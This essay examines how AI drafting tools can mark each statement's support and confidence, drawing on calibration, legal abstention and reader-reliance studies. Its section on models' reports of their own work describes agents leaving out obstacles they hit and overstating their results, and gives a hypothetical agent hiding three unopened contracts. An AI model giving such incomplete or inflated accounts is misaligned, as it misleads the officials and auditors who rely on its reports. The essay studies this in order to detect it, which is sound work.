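A notice that a model helped write a report covers every sentence equally, including those taken word for word from the officer's notes. The model could instead attach an epistemic mark to each statement to show how well supported it is. The mark could show that the model quoted the statement, paraphrased it from a named source, inferred it from other statements or found no support for it. The model could also give a confidence, such as 80%, or abstain. Such marks help only if most are accurate and readers respond to them sensibly.

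### A case summary with marks

Suppose the official who decides the tenant's compensation claim asks a model to summarise the housing file, which now includes a scan of the inspector's notebook. The model marks how reliable each line of its summary is.

| Line in the summary | Mark | What the official can check |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector found damp in two of the six flats. | Paraphrased from the inspector's notes, line 3 | Whether line 3 gives those numbers |
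| "Tenant in flat 4 thinks leak started after roof work in March." | Quoted from the inspector's notes, line 9 | Whether line 9 has exactly those words |
| The contractor finished the roof work on 14 March. | Paraphrased from the contractor's invoice | Whether the invoice gives that date for this building |
| The roof work caused the leak. | Inferred from the two lines above | Whether the conclusion follows |
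| Leaks from faulty roof work usually appear within two weeks. | Unverified | Whether any reliable source supports this |
| Cause of the damp in the other flat | No answer, because the file does not give one | Whether the file really lacks this information |

The marks show the official that the fourth line is less reliable than the first. It rests on a tenant's belief and a date, which together do not establish the cause, so he can ask for a survey of the roof before he decides.

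The marks show how well a statement is supported, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. The quotation is accurate even if the tenant is mistaken. The marks also don't show what the summary leaves out, such as the inspector's note that her moisture meter gave erratic readings.

The label "paraphrased" can also hide a poor fit between a statement and its source. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that people who assess legal answers use finer labels, including one for partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim. If 14 March is the date on the invoice, for example, it shows only that the contractor sent the bill that day. It is better to narrow the sentence to that fact. Taranukhin and Shwartz count narrowing a claim, asking for a missing fact and abstaining as proper responses, but they warn that a blanket refusal withholds information that the sources support.

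### What a confidence figure means

An official can check a quotation against the notes, but he cannot check a single "80%" that way. He needs to know how often the model's 80% statements are true. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its statements that are true. The table compares two imaginary models that each make 1,000 statements.

| Stated confidence | Number of statements | True, well-calibrated model | True, overconfident model |
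|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 510 (85%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 195 (65%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |

If the official checks only the statements marked below 95%, he checks 400 with either model. Of the 600 he doesn't check, 30 are false with the well-calibrated model and 90 are false with the overconfident one.

Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of statements in each group. For the overconfident model it is

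0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.125

and for the other model it is zero.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in deciding which statements to check. The first model makes 870 true statements out of 1,000, so it would also be calibrated if it gave every statement 87%. The official needs figures that separate likely errors from the rest, and evidence of the model's calibration on similar work, because good calibration on general knowledge may not carry over to housing files.

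### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of models score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, so a model with even a small chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Models that can search for sources have the same incentive to guess when the search fails.

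Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering scores above zero on average only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) In ordinary grading t is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right scores above zero on average.

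OpenAI's summary of the research compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the penalties to the rates Kalai and colleagues published in that summary.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
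| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly better by the usual measure, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. With a penalty for wrong answers, even the cautious model scores lower than one that never answers. The test instructions did not mention a penalty, and both models might have abstained more often if told of one.

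### When the right authority is missing

A lawyer looking for a case to support an argument may find that none exists. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir tested whether models recognise this. The test used 5,314 passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a court cited an earlier case, but the description of what that case decided was missing. The model had to choose the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the correct answer.

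Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were "decision models", a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. Decision models are also built on language models, but they return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives results for three models of each type.

| Model | Chose a wrong description when none was right | Chose "none" when the right description was there |
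|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected the right description about a quarter of the time. Users of a decision model can change this balance by setting how probable "none" must be before the model abstains. Decision models were not better at every setting. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain unnecessarily as often as Gemini, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the cases with no right answer, while Gemini recognised 62.2%.

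The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is k times as bad, the scoring rule above gives a threshold of k/(1 + k), which is 83% for k = 5 and 91% for k = 10. For k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less, but sent more than half of the passages to a person. A court might accept that much review for a final judgment, but would probably find it too slow for routine research.

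Demir also ran a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna gave its confidence with each answer. When no description was right, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong choices. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Its confidence was still informative, since treating every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention reduced its wrong choices to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. To find such a cut-off, a user needs a set of questions with known answers.

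The study mostly used small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the best models of late 2026 may abstain more reliably. The missing authorities were also artificial, whereas a real case may be unusable because a later court overruled it, which a short passage would not show.

### Confidence on unsettled law and missing facts

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that people can choose when to be sceptical of a model because they can measure its uncertainty. But the measured uncertainty depends on the method. The article cites a scenario from an earlier study in which one method implied that the model's answer would flip at least 28% of the time, and another at most 3.5%. A percentage in a court record would therefore need a note of how the tool produced it.

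In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 disputes under Indian contract law, adapted from real cases with names and other identifying details removed. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI, whose confidence averaged 9.1, was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the disputes, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2. A confidence of 9 out of 10 is therefore much stronger evidence that the answer is right from some products than from others.

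The instructions probably made the chatbots look worse. They told each one to act as a Supreme Court judge and reach a definitive verdict, so none could abstain. Some of the disputes depended on whether a law applied to older contracts, which was unsettled because India's Supreme Court had recalled its 2022 ruling on the point. A careful lawyer would have explained this uncertainty instead of giving a verdict.

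Missing facts cause a related problem. Lou and Shin cite work by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed values for missing details 41.1% of the time. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason better made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better. A mark reading "assumed: the other party is a private company" would help a self-represented litigant who forgot to mention that the other party is a federal agency, because the litigant could correct the assumption without knowing any law.

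### Models' reports of their own work

An agent's report of its own work can also be wrong, even when its statements about the sources are right. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that, in two of its tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had run into, such as a file they could not find. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

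In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, also reports exaggeration by two models it asked to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. The task was harder than most office work, so their failure is weak evidence about routine tasks. The overstatement is more relevant because an official who delegates a task often sees only the report.

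An auditor might give an agent 40 contracts, three of which will not open. If the agent reports "no refund clauses found" without mentioning those three, the auditor would wrongly believe it had checked all 40, even if its reliability marks on the other 37 were all correct. The software that runs the agent can log every file the agent opens. The auditor could compare that log with the list of contracts to find the three unopened ones without relying on the agent's report.

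### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that stated uncertainty can help. In its experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was right half the time. The table shows the estimated share of questions they answered correctly.

| Help that people received | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
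|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without stated uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some answers beginning "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some answers with an impersonal expression of uncertainty | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Overall, stated uncertainty helped people reject wrong answers, with no visible drop in their use of right ones. But people without the AI system still did much better on the questions it got wrong than people who used it.

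A cost appears when the uncertain answers are separated from the rest. With the impersonal wording, people were correct 94.8% of the time when the system gave a right answer without hedging, and 83.1% when it hedged. For wrong answers, hedging raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. So a hedge lost 11.7 percentage points on a right answer and gained 15.2 on a wrong one. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, hedging helps only when more than

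11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2) ≈ 43%

of the hedged answers are wrong. If accepting a false statement is five times as bad as rejecting a true one, the figure falls to about 13%. A tool for official records should therefore hedge more readily than one for casual questions, though not on every sentence.

The wording of a mark also affects how much people rely on a statement. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". Few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "quite sure" to differ so much, so official documents would need a short list of marks with published definitions.

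More detailed marks do not necessarily make readers more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers with no marks, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a score for each step opened the linked sources for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks. None of the formats made people's answers more accurate. The researchers deliberately used the model's own uncertainty scores, which are often overconfident, so more accurate scores might have produced better results.

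Larger samples also show small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer on gardening, mathematics or medicine. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the randomly assigned indicator influenced people about as much as the content did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, and explaining the uncertainty made no difference.

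Links to sources have had clearer benefits. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people judged short factual answers. When the answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. But 189 of the 308 never opened a link, and links made people more confident even in wrong answers. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a model's citations.

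All of these experiments used members of the public answering questions for a small payment. Caseworkers know the subject better and may have to defend their decisions, but they handle many more files and have less time for each.

### Whether marks improve checking

The main argument for marking reliability is that nobody has time to check everything. If a report has 100 statements, ten of them false, a supervisor who checks 20 at random will catch two errors on average. If seven of the ten errors are among the 20 statements marked least certain, a supervisor who checks those 20 will catch seven. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a confidence indicator could help decide "how much research I should put in myself".

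Sceptics reply that people ignore warnings. The major chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers anyway. But readers can't tell from a permanent notice which sentence to doubt. Marks would have the same weakness if a cautious supplier labelled almost everything "unverified". *I'm Not Sure, But…* advises regulators not to impose blanket requirements on stated uncertainty until there is more research. A narrower rule could cover only what Taranukhin and Shwartz call consequential claims, such as a deadline or an accusation, where a mistake could change what someone does.

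Wrongly marking a statement "verified" is more dangerous than leaving it unmarked, because the mark gives readers a reason not to check. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to repeat the checks.

How often a tool can make this mistake before the marks do harm depends on the reader. Suppose an official checks half of all statements when there are no marks, so half of the false ones get through. With marks, he checks 5% of the "verified" statements and 90% of the others. If the tool wrongly marks a share v of false statements as verified, the share of false statements that get through is

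0.95v + 0.10(1 − v)

which is below one half only if v is less than about 47%. In Demir's main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a description in 38% of cases where none was right, and GPT-6 Luna in 67%. If a tool marked each of those choices as verified, the marks would help this official with Gemini and make things worse with Luna.

Marks that describe a specific check are safer than a general verdict such as "verified", which doesn't show what anyone checked. With a mark such as "These words appear on page 4", readers can see at once if the claim is false, and they can judge for themselves what the words prove.

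### Lost marks and shifted blame

Marks in the margin or in coloured text disappear when someone pastes a sentence into another document. The model can avoid this by naming the source in the sentence. If someone copies "According to the tenant, the leak began after the roof work", readers can still see that the claim is the tenant's, unless the sentence is rewritten. This works well for attributions and inferences, but badly for percentages. Few officials would write "there is an 80% chance that the contractor finished in March", and a later reader would not know whose estimate it was.

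Marks could also weaken sign-off. An officer might defend a false sentence by saying the software had marked it as quoted. Courts have not accepted similar excuses from lawyers who blamed AI for their citations, and agencies could state in their rules that a signature covers the marks as well as the text. Marks could even make signers more accountable, since someone who signs a sentence marked "unverified" cannot later claim to have had no warning.

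That gives signers a reason to remove the marks before filing, and suppliers a reason to use too many. Some participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* suspected the second motive, and one suggested that the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". An agency can deal with removal by keeping the marked draft with the final version. It can discourage overuse by measuring how many statements marked "unverified" turn out to be well supported, and comparing suppliers on the result.

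### Marks from the drafting model and from a separate checker

A model that writes a false statement can also wrongly mark it as reliable. When GPT-5 approved wrong pages in Verma's citation tests, for example, it usually wrote that the page explicitly supported the point. A separate checker is less likely to repeat the drafting model's mistake, but it may be unable to determine why the drafting model included the statement. Whether the drafting model or a separate checker should mark a statement therefore depends on the kind of mark.

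| Mark | Best source for it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Ordinary text search | The quotation may be out of context |
| Paraphrased from a named source | A separate model that has the source, with a person checking important points | It may accept a passage on the same topic |
| Inferred or assumed | The drafting model | It may leave out an assumption |
| Unverified | A separate checker with access to the whole file | The support may be outside the file |
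| Confidence | A model tested on similar questions | The figures may not carry over to new kinds of work |

Two models can make the same mistakes. In Demir's test, requiring a second model to agree only halved Gemini's wrong citations, so when Gemini was wrong, the second model chose the same wrong description about half the time. Agreement between models is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if their errors were independent.

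Cost rarely rules out using a second model. In the main test without missing answers, pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini at about 1/55 of the price. Confidentiality is a greater obstacle for courts and police forces that cannot send files to an outside company. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities in about 90 minutes on a single workstation graphics card. The trained model matched Jev's accuracy and was slightly better calibrated, so an agency could run a similar checker on its own computers. But the model also reproduced Jev's mistakes, and an agency would have to test its checker on the agency's own documents.

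Any checker also depends on which records the agency has kept. It could mark "The leak in flat 4 began after the roof work in March" as only partly supported if it had the inspector's notebook, where the notes record this as what the tenant thinks. With only the signed inspection report, it would mark the sentence as fully supported because the same sentence appears there.
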